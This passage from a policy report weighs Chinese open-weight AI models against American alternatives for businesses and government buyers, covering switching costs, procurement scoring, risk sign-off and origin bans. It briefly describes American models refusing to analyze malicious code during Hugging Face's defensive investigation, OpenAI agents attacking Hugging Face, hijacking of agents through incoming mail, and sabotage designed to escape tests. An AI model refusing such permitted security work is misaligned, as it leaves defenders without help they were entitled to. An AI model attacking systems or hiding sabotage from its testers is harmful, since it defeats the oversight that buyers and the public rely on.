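Companies that rent an open-weight model from a cloud service have less protection. Nolan reports that Moonshot was in early talks seeking up to 30% of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from services based on Kimi K3. A cloud company that agreed to 30% would have to raise its price by about 43% to keep the same income (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43).

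An increase of that size could reverse the choice in the worked example. If hosting fees made up all of C's running cost, that cost would rise from $0.8 million to $1.14 million a year. Adding expected losses would bring C's total to $2.34 million, slightly more than G's $2.3 million. A firm that ran C on its own servers under the old license would avoid the increase.

### What removal would cost

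DoorDash's six months for its most difficult case is far less than the 36 to 42 months Pine Belt, the Alabama phone company, expected to need for its network. Replacing a model doesn't require tower work or equipment deliveries. Engineers can run the new model beside the old one, compare their answers and move the work over gradually. If a program uses a model without much customization, switching may require little more than changing a setting and repeating the tests.

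Fine-tuned models take longer to replace because the company has to train the replacement on its own data. It can reuse that data and its tests if it has kept them. If four engineers who each cost $250,000 a year need six months to replace C in the worked example, the replacement costs $0.5 million. C's advantage of $0.3 million a year would cover that in 20 months.

Companies already switch models voluntarily. Thomson Reuters moved document-review tasks from Claude to its Qwen-based model, and Harvey customized closed American models before turning to Kimi K3.

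DoorDash was under investigation, so it had a reason to make switching sound easy, and it has more engineers than most businesses. A small firm that buys software containing a Chinese model would have to replace the software, because it can't replace the model itself. A sudden ban would also send many companies to the same few alternatives at once. Still, the evidence doesn't support the prediction that removing these models would be as slow as removing Huawei's equipment. The cost is harder to compare, because nobody knows how many hidden derivatives of these models exist.

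Removing the models from American companies would also not stop people from misusing them. The committees describe attacks on several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the fall of 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The attacker would have had that tool even if no bank had used DeepSeek.

### Renting from an American supplier

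A company that avoids Chinese models may come to depend on an American developer instead. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open technology, argues that open models let companies own their infrastructure, while a subscription only lets them rent it. Subscribers do risk losing access. Nolan reports that the US government briefly suspended foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 on national security grounds. Foreign customers had no copy of the model that they could run themselves during the suspension.

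| | Huawei or ZTE equipment | Downloaded open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier raise the price of what a firm already uses? | Only for parts and support | No | Yes, if the contract allows |
| Can the supplier withdraw it? | Only parts, updates and support | Only newer versions | Yes |
| Who can change how it works? | Mainly the supplier | The firm | Mainly the supplier |
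| How long does replacement take? | 36 to 42 months (Pine Belt) | From almost no time to six months (DoorDash) | Probably about as long as for an open-weight model |

The supplier's control is sometimes an advantage. If someone finds a way around a closed model's safeguards, the supplier can block it for every customer. A company that runs a downloaded model has to notice and fix the problem on its own.

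Competition limits how much closed suppliers can charge. Anthropic's Fable 5 cost about twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses in Ramp's data bought from Anthropic. Ramp's lead economist concluded that businesses won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough.

A strict risk threshold weakens that protection. If the firm in the worked example accepts at most a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of disaster, it can't threaten to leave G for C. If no other model passes, G's developer can keep raising the price until the firm would rather have no agent. A firm with such a threshold should therefore look for a second model that passes before signing a contract, even if the firm doesn't plan to use that model.

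### Origin, interests and alternatives

Some researchers think the debate pays too much attention to the model. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hall quotes Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at the AI hosting company Hugging Face, as saying that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including an agent's permissions. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face first used American models to investigate. They refused to analyze some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese model instead.

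One incident is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the earlier test results, in which safety varied widely among American models. Knowing a model's country of origin is a poor substitute for testing its safety. Origin matters more for the risk of a ban and the risk of hidden sabotage, which is hard to detect by testing.

Warnings about Chinese models can also benefit American developers, because a company that gives up Qwen may become their customer. The committees consulted some of these developers, and Anthropic demonstrated its Mythos model to members of the Homeland Security Committee in May. *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes industry experts who call the inquiry politically driven and expect it to raise costs for American companies and consumers. Chinese developers have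 just as much to gain from that view. The committees also propose a program to build American open-weight models, which would compete with closed ones, so their proposals don't simply favor the large American developers.

That program responds to the explanation that the two sides come closest to agreeing on, which is that companies use Chinese models because they lack a good American alternative at the same price. In the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), the chairmen accept that companies have practical reasons for their choice, including a wish not to rely on a few closed suppliers. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models.

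In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), cybersecurity expert Mark Montgomery also blames the United States for not competing seriously in cheap open models. But he expects companies to "ignore security and safety issues in pursuit of a lower front end cost" in any case. If he is right, an American model would have to match the Chinese ones on price as well as quality.

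There is some evidence of demand for a competitive American open-weight model. Lambert and Brand found that two American open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, had 17 to 20 times as many downloads as their benchmark for models of that size. A competitive American model would reduce the risk of a ban and the dependence on Chinese developers, but users could still remove its safeguards.

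## Procurement rules and who may accept a risk

A private firm can weigh price, safety and dependence however it likes, but a government agency usually has to publish its method of choosing before it sees any bids. Under some methods, the agency sets a limit on risk and picks the lowest-priced bid that meets it. Under others, it trades safety against price. Some governments also exclude suppliers by nationality.

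### Lowest price or best value

American agencies call the simplest method of choosing among bids "lowest price technically acceptable". The agency lists its minimum requirements, passes or fails each bid, and buys the cheapest one that passes. A bidder gets no credit for exceeding a requirement. If safety is one of the requirements, this amounts to setting a risk threshold and then comparing prices.

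In best-value selection, a safer bid can win even if it costs more. European buyers often score bids on price and quality, then add the scores using published weights. American officials more often compare the bids in writing and must explain why a better bid is worth its extra cost. Wifcon's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul of Part 15* lists another approach in the rewritten US rules, which is to buy the highest-rated bid as long as its price is fair and reasonable.

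### One tender, three possible winners

Suppose a public agency wants the same kind of letter-answering agent that the firm in the worked example wanted. It receives bids for C, G and an invented model M, which has half C's ordinary incidents and half its chance of disaster.

The agency gives the cheapest bid 100 points for price and the others proportionally fewer, so a bid at twice the lowest price gets 50. For safety, each bid starts with 100 points and loses 20 for every 1% of staged hijacking attempts that succeed.

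| | C | M | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, $ million a year | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Hijacking attempts that succeed | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Yearly chance of disaster | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Price plus expected loss, $ million a year | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Price points | 100 | 66.7 | 40 |
| Safety points | 20 | 60 | 80 |

Any of the three can win.

| Method | Winner |
|---|---|
| Lowest price, if at most 5% of hijackings succeed | C |
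| Lowest price, if at most 2% succeed | M |
| Lowest price, if at most 1% succeed | G |
| Points, with 30% of the weight on safety | C (76.0, M 64.7, G 52.0) |
| Points, with 50% on safety | M (63.3, C 60.0, G 60.0) |
| Points, with 70% on safety | G (68.0, M 62.0, C 44.0) |
| Highest rated for safety at a fair price | G |
| Lowest price plus expected loss | M |

The official who sets the pass mark or the weights therefore largely decides which model the agency buys, perhaps without realizing what that choice implies. With a 30% weight on safety, the agency refuses to pay $0.4 million more for M, although M would avoid $0.6 million of expected loss. With a 70% weight, it pays $0.8 million more for G than for M to avoid a further $0.3 million of expected loss, or about $2.67 for each dollar of loss avoided. An agency can check its weights by calculating these amounts before it publishes the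 tender.

This way of scoring price has another flaw. Suppose a fourth bidder offers a $0.5 million model that is so easy to hijack that it gets no safety points. This bid sets a new lowest price, which reduces everyone else's price points. With equal weights, G now has 52.5 points, M 50.8, the new bid 50.0 and C 41.3. The agency buys G instead of M because of a bid it rejects. It could prevent this by scoring prices against a fixed amount, such as its budget.

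A pass mark makes small measurement errors important. If the agency stages 1,000 attacks, a model with a true rate of exactly 2% will have a measured rate above the 2% limit in a little over 40% of tests. M would then lose to a model that costs $0.8 million more.

### Legal limits on buying by price

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main US federal purchasing rules, civilian agencies must avoid the lowest-price method as far as practicable when they are mainly buying information technology or cybersecurity services. DoD, GSA and NASA's *Lowest Price Technically Acceptable Source Selection Process* put these limits into effect in February 2021.

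According to SamSearch's *Lowest price technically acceptable source selection process*, an agency may use the method only if it can define its minimum requirements clearly, expects little or no value from a bid that exceeds them, and determines that the lowest price reflects the total cost, including operation and support. The purchase of an AI agent that reads mail from strangers would rarely qualify, because fewer hijackings are nearly always worth something.

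The Defense Department has its own limits on the lowest-price method, which also apply to commercial products and services, according to CustomsMobile's *Procedures for solicitation, evaluation, and award*. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, estimated that the Army, Navy and Air Force had used the method for about a quarter of their competitive contracts and orders worth $5 million or more in fiscal 2017. The department hadn't yet put the limits into its regulations, so the estimate doesn't measure their effect.

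Agencies first adopted interim versions of the new federal purchasing rules, and the government is now turning them into formal rules, according to Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*. The lowest-price method remains available. Congress set the limits on it by statute, so regulators can't abolish them by rewriting the regulation.

In the European Union, public buyers must choose the "most economically advantageous tender". The 2014 directive allows them to judge tenders by price alone unless a member state forbids it. They can also count costs over a product's whole life, or score quality against price. Britain's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, replaced the phrase with "most advantageous tender" to make clear that the cheapest bid need not win.

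Very low introductory prices can make any of these methods misleading. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the US government, arranged for each agency to use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for $1 or less for a limited period. At those prices the safest of the three costs about the same as the others, but an agency that compares only first-year prices ignores what it will pay once its staff depend on the model.

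### Signing for the risk that remains

Someone has to accept the residual risk of whatever an agency buys. Under NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, each organization decides how much risk is tolerable and should document the risks that remain for buyers and users. Two agencies could therefore follow the framework faithfully and reach opposite decisions about C.

NIST's separate framework for the security of federal computer systems is more specific about who decides. A senior "authorizing official" reviews the test results and known weaknesses, then authorizes or rejects the system. This official may delegate much of the work but not the acceptance of risk.

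The US military requires more senior officials to accept larger risks. Its safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, classifies a loss of $10 million or more as "catastrophic". On the standard's example scale, a catastrophic loss is a "high" risk if its probability over a system's life is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, and a "serious" risk if the probability is lower but at least 1 in a million. A program manager may accept low and medium risks, a more senior program executive may accept serious ones, and only the top acquisition official of the service or agency may accept high ones.

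If the military applied this scale to the worked example, the contract's length would affect who had to accept the risk. Over one year, G's 1 in 2,000 chance of disaster is a serious risk and C's 1 in 500 chance is a high one, so a more senior official must sign for C. Over five years, G's chance rises to about 1 in 400, so both models are high risks. A manager could avoid the top official by splitting a five-year purchase of G into one-year contracts, although the total risk would stay the same.

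Requiring a named official to sign for a risk makes it harder for an organization to take on a risk that nobody chose. But that official may get most of the blame for a disaster and little credit for savings, and so has a reason to refuse even a sensible risk. An official under pressure to launch a system may instead sign without reading much. The official also accepts the risk on behalf of the people whose records are in the system, who usually have no say.

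### The American rules for AI

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued two memoranda for federal agencies, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. Covington's *OMB Issues First Trump 2.0 Era Requirements* (2025) describes them as replacements for Biden-era memoranda.

M-25-21 sets stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. The minimum practices include testing before use, an impact assessment and continuing monitoring (*Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*). Agencies must also train operators, provide human oversight, offer a way to appeal, and consult users and the public. An official must accept the risk by signing the impact assessment, but the memorandum sets no numerical limit. Agencies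 had until April 2026 to make each high-impact system comply or shut it down, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice for a particular system. The officer must find in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk to rights or safety, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB. Saving money is not a ground for a waiver, so an agency couldn't skip the tests on C just because C was cheap. An agency with a very tight budget might still argue that it could not do critical work without C.

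Agencies can probably avoid the safeguards for high-impact AI more easily by classifying a system as outside that category than by seeking a waiver. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government's personnel office told agencies that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants likely isn't high-impact. That is reasonable if officials make up their own minds, but if they accept nearly every recommendation, the AI is effectively making the decision without the required safeguards.

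M-25-22 applies to tenders issued after October 1, 2025, but not to national security purchases, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Purchasing teams must check for lock-in and trouble moving data before they award a contract, according to Centre Law Group's *Current OMB Requirements for Federal AI Use and Procurement*. In the earlier five-year example, the ability to leave at no cost is worth up to $0.72 million to a firm that would otherwise be stuck with C.

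GSA turned some of these ideas into a standard contract clause, in force since October 19, 2026. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the government can test a language model for safety, among other things, and suspend its use at any time. A contractor has seven days to report a change that materially weakens the model's guardrails. This requirement helps because a test result applies only to the version tested. The clause will stay in effect until GSA withdraws it or adopts it through formal rulemaking.

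If the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failure, the contractor pays at most 25% of the order's value toward decommissioning the system. On a one-year order for C at $0.8 million, that limit is $0.2 million. If decommissioning cost $1.0 million, the agency would pay the other $0.8 million. The limit on an order for G would be $0.5 million, so the cheaper order gives the agency less protection against decommissioning costs.

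The clause applies when the government buys a system with an important language-model function that processes government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It doesn't cover AI that a contractor uses only internally, so a contractor could use C for its own planning without following the clause.

Purchasing rules can also select for qualities other than safety. GSA reserved the right to check models for "unsolicited ideological content". *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who objected that people could understand the phrase very differently. In October 2026 the Pentagon issued its own guidance on buying "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral AI (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A vague requirement lets officials reject a safe, cheap model for other reasons.

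### Acceptable risk in Europe and Britain

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Article 9 requires that the remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, be "judged to be acceptable", but it sets no numerical limit. The duty falls on the provider, usually the developer, and for most of the listed uses the provider also checks its own compliance. In the American system, an official of the agency that uses the AI signs to accept the risk.

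The provider must also reduce risks as far as technically feasible through the system's design. Read literally, this is stricter than ALARP, which lets an organization leave out a precaution that costs grossly more than it is worth. In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) called similar wording in an early draft unworkable. They wanted providers to make reasonable judgments that consider costs and benefits, with guidance from regulators and input from the people affected. The final wording still leaves much of that judgment to companies that profit from finding the risk acceptable.

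EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Public buyers can already write similar duties into their contracts, and the European Commission has published model clauses for that purpose.

Britain has no general AI law of this kind, and its code of practice for AI cybersecurity is voluntary. The UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* explains the code. An organization that follows it may use a poorly documented or poorly secured model, but has to justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add protections. If C were such a model, the agency could still buy it, and the written justification would help an auditor or journalist who later asked why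 it had taken the risk.

### Bans by country of origin

A ban on foreign models doesn't require a safety score. Several such bans exist in the United States, and most cover only certain companies or parts of government.

| Rule | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Section 889 of the 2019 defense act | Huawei, ZTE and three other Chinese equipment makers, for agencies and their contractors | In force |
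| 2026 defense act | DeepSeek's models, in Pentagon systems and in work on Pentagon contracts | In force, with waivers for uses such as research |
| List of Chinese military companies | Pentagon contracts with listed companies | In force since June 2026 |
| State orders in Texas, New York and Virginia | DeepSeek on government devices | Issued in 2025 |
| House committees' proposal | Chinese-developed models in federal systems, contract work and high-risk infrastructure functions | Proposal |

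The company lists can change quickly. In July 2026, DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul* (2026) told contracting officers not to apply the definition of a Chinese military company to Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. A rule against contracts with Alibaba also does little to prevent the use of a free model that can be downloaded without a contract.

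A broader, bipartisan proposal to ban AI from foreign adversaries in federal agencies has been before Congress since June 2025 (Baksh and Friedman, 2025, *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech*). The two House committees that investigated Airbnb and DoorDash now want a similar ban that also covers contract work. Bot Mutiny reports that they would allow waivers through a narrow process. Another bill, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, which would leave the choice to buyers.

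GSA considered a much wider ban but dropped it. Its first draft clause, quoted in Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*, would have prohibited all foreign AI systems and components in work on GSA contracts, including French and Canadian models as well as Chinese ones. Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies had major concerns that even the revised clause might exclude open-source AI, according to Will (2026), *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.

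Under the final clause, prime contractors don't have to apply the foreign-control requirements to "fully open" models, whose developers publish the code and training data as well as the weights. The exception doesn't cover models with only public weights. The distinction makes some sense because outsiders can search published training data for deliberate tampering, though they may not find it among billions of documents.

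The European Commission has proposed "sovereignty" requirements for cloud companies that sell to the public sector, according to Inside Government Contracts. Such rules could disadvantage American suppliers for much the same reason that American rules disadvantage Chinese ones.

### What a ban can cost

The FCC argued that a ban on Huawei would be easier to enforce than a test and would also cover hidden sabotage. Both arguments apply to AI models too, but a ban can remove an option that is safe and cheap.

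Suppose M is the only Chinese model in the tender. The agency limits successful hijackings to 2%, so a ban on Chinese models would force it to buy G. G costs $0.8 million a year more than M but avoids $0.3 million of expected loss, so the ban's net cost is $0.5 million a year. The ban is worth it if M's origin adds more than a 1 in 400 yearly chance of a $200 million disaster that the tests don't measure ($0.5 million ÷ $200 million). Nobody has a reliable estimate of that chance for any Chinese model. A government might reasonably act on a lower chance than a single agency would, since one hidden fault could affect hundreds of agencies at once.

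Without a safety limit, the ban can make the agency less safe. If the agency takes the lowest bid among models whose price plus expected loss it can afford, say up to $2.2 million, it buys C with or without the ban. If it instead chooses the model with the lowest total of price and expected loss, the ban makes it switch from M to C, which doubles its expected loss from $0.6 million to $1.2 million. A ban on origin therefore works better alongside a safety test than as a replacement for one.

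A wider ban could cost private companies a great deal. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that Lindy, an AI startup, moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, which its chief executive expected to save millions. Under a ban, Lindy and its customers would have to pay that money, though society wouldn't lose all of it, since some would go to American developers.

### Testing before restricting

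Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a former State Department adviser, thinks the United States should neither ignore Chinese models nor rush to ban them. In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, published by Just Security, he argues that a ban can't recall models people have already downloaded, and that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies.

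Remler's plan starts with quick public tests of Chinese models, preferably with allied governments. Remler says that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the government withheld the results for months. NIST would then turn measures such as resistance to hijacking into voluntary standards for all models, American or foreign. Cloud companies and large buyers might adopt them first, and federal purchasing rules could later make them binding. Remler estimates that a robust testing program would cost $60 million a year, about 1% of the approved cost of removing Huawei and ZTE equipment.

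The standards would matter because some suppliers currently give buyers little help. Remler notes that, according to its documentation, Microsoft has not evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly, including Chinese open-weight ones, and leaves their safety evaluation to the customer. A small agency that rents such a model may be accepting a risk that neither it nor Microsoft has measured.

In the last step, the Commerce Department could use the results to restrict particular developers, models or uses. Remler cites two precedents. In 2024 the department banned the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software because Russian law could force the company to help the intelligence services. In 2025 it banned a whole category of Chinese and Russian technology for internet-connected cars.

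The Kaspersky precedent fits the plan poorly, because the department considered the risk unacceptable however well the software performed. If legal control by a foreign government is enough to justify a ban, better test results wouldn't exempt a model from it. If it isn't enough, an American model with equally bad results should face the same restriction. But the authority Remler proposes covers only technology linked to foreign adversaries.

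His standards also test for ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. Such alignment matters in a model that teaches history, but hardly in one that answers letters about parcels. Applying this test to every use might exclude nearly all Chinese models, which would in effect be a ban based on origin. Separate standards for each kind of use would avoid this.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring all models, including American ones, to pass safety tests before entering the market. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. This would hold equally dangerous models to the same limit, but it would do less than a ban to prevent deliberate sabotage, which a foreign developer could design to escape the tests. It would also cost American developers more than a ban, so they have a commercial reason to prefer banning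 their competitors.

### Whether the rules change what agencies buy

There is little direct evidence that purchasing rules lead agencies to buy safer AI. Most of the evidence so far comes from older rules. GSA's clause had been in force for less than two months by early December 2026. An audit could eventually compare the hijacking scores of models that agencies bought before and after the clause took effect.

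Contractors don't always follow security rules in their contracts. Remler cites NIST's SP 800-171, which protects sensitive but unclassified information at defense contractors, as a voluntary standard that became binding. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general audited a group of contractors and found that they did not consistently apply the required protections, including basic ones such as strong passwords. The rule may still have improved security, since the audit didn't show how the contractors would have behaved without it. But an agency that relies on a contractor's promise should check it.

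Agencies have also had trouble meeting deadlines for AI. Most of the systems that agencies first reported in 2024 as affecting rights or safety received extensions of up to a year under the Biden-era version of the minimum practices. An extension can give an agency time to test a useful system properly, but the public bears the risk from the untested system in the meantime.

Origin bans seem to have limited reach beyond the buyers they bind. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that between 2015 and 2021, nearly 1,700 state and local bodies bought equipment or services from the five companies covered by Section 889. The figure shows how many public buyers a federal rule can leave out, but it doesn't measure the ban's effect, because many of the purchases came before it.

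The best evidence on award methods comes from the EU. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2023 that many member states still awarded most contracts on price alone, years after the directive encouraged them to consider quality. It also found that the share of tenders with only one bidder rose from 23.5% in 2011 to 41.8% in 2021. When there is only one bidder, the weights on price and quality can't change who wins. A pass mark for safety can still stop the agency from buying an unsafe model if the agency is willing to reject the only bid and buy nothing.
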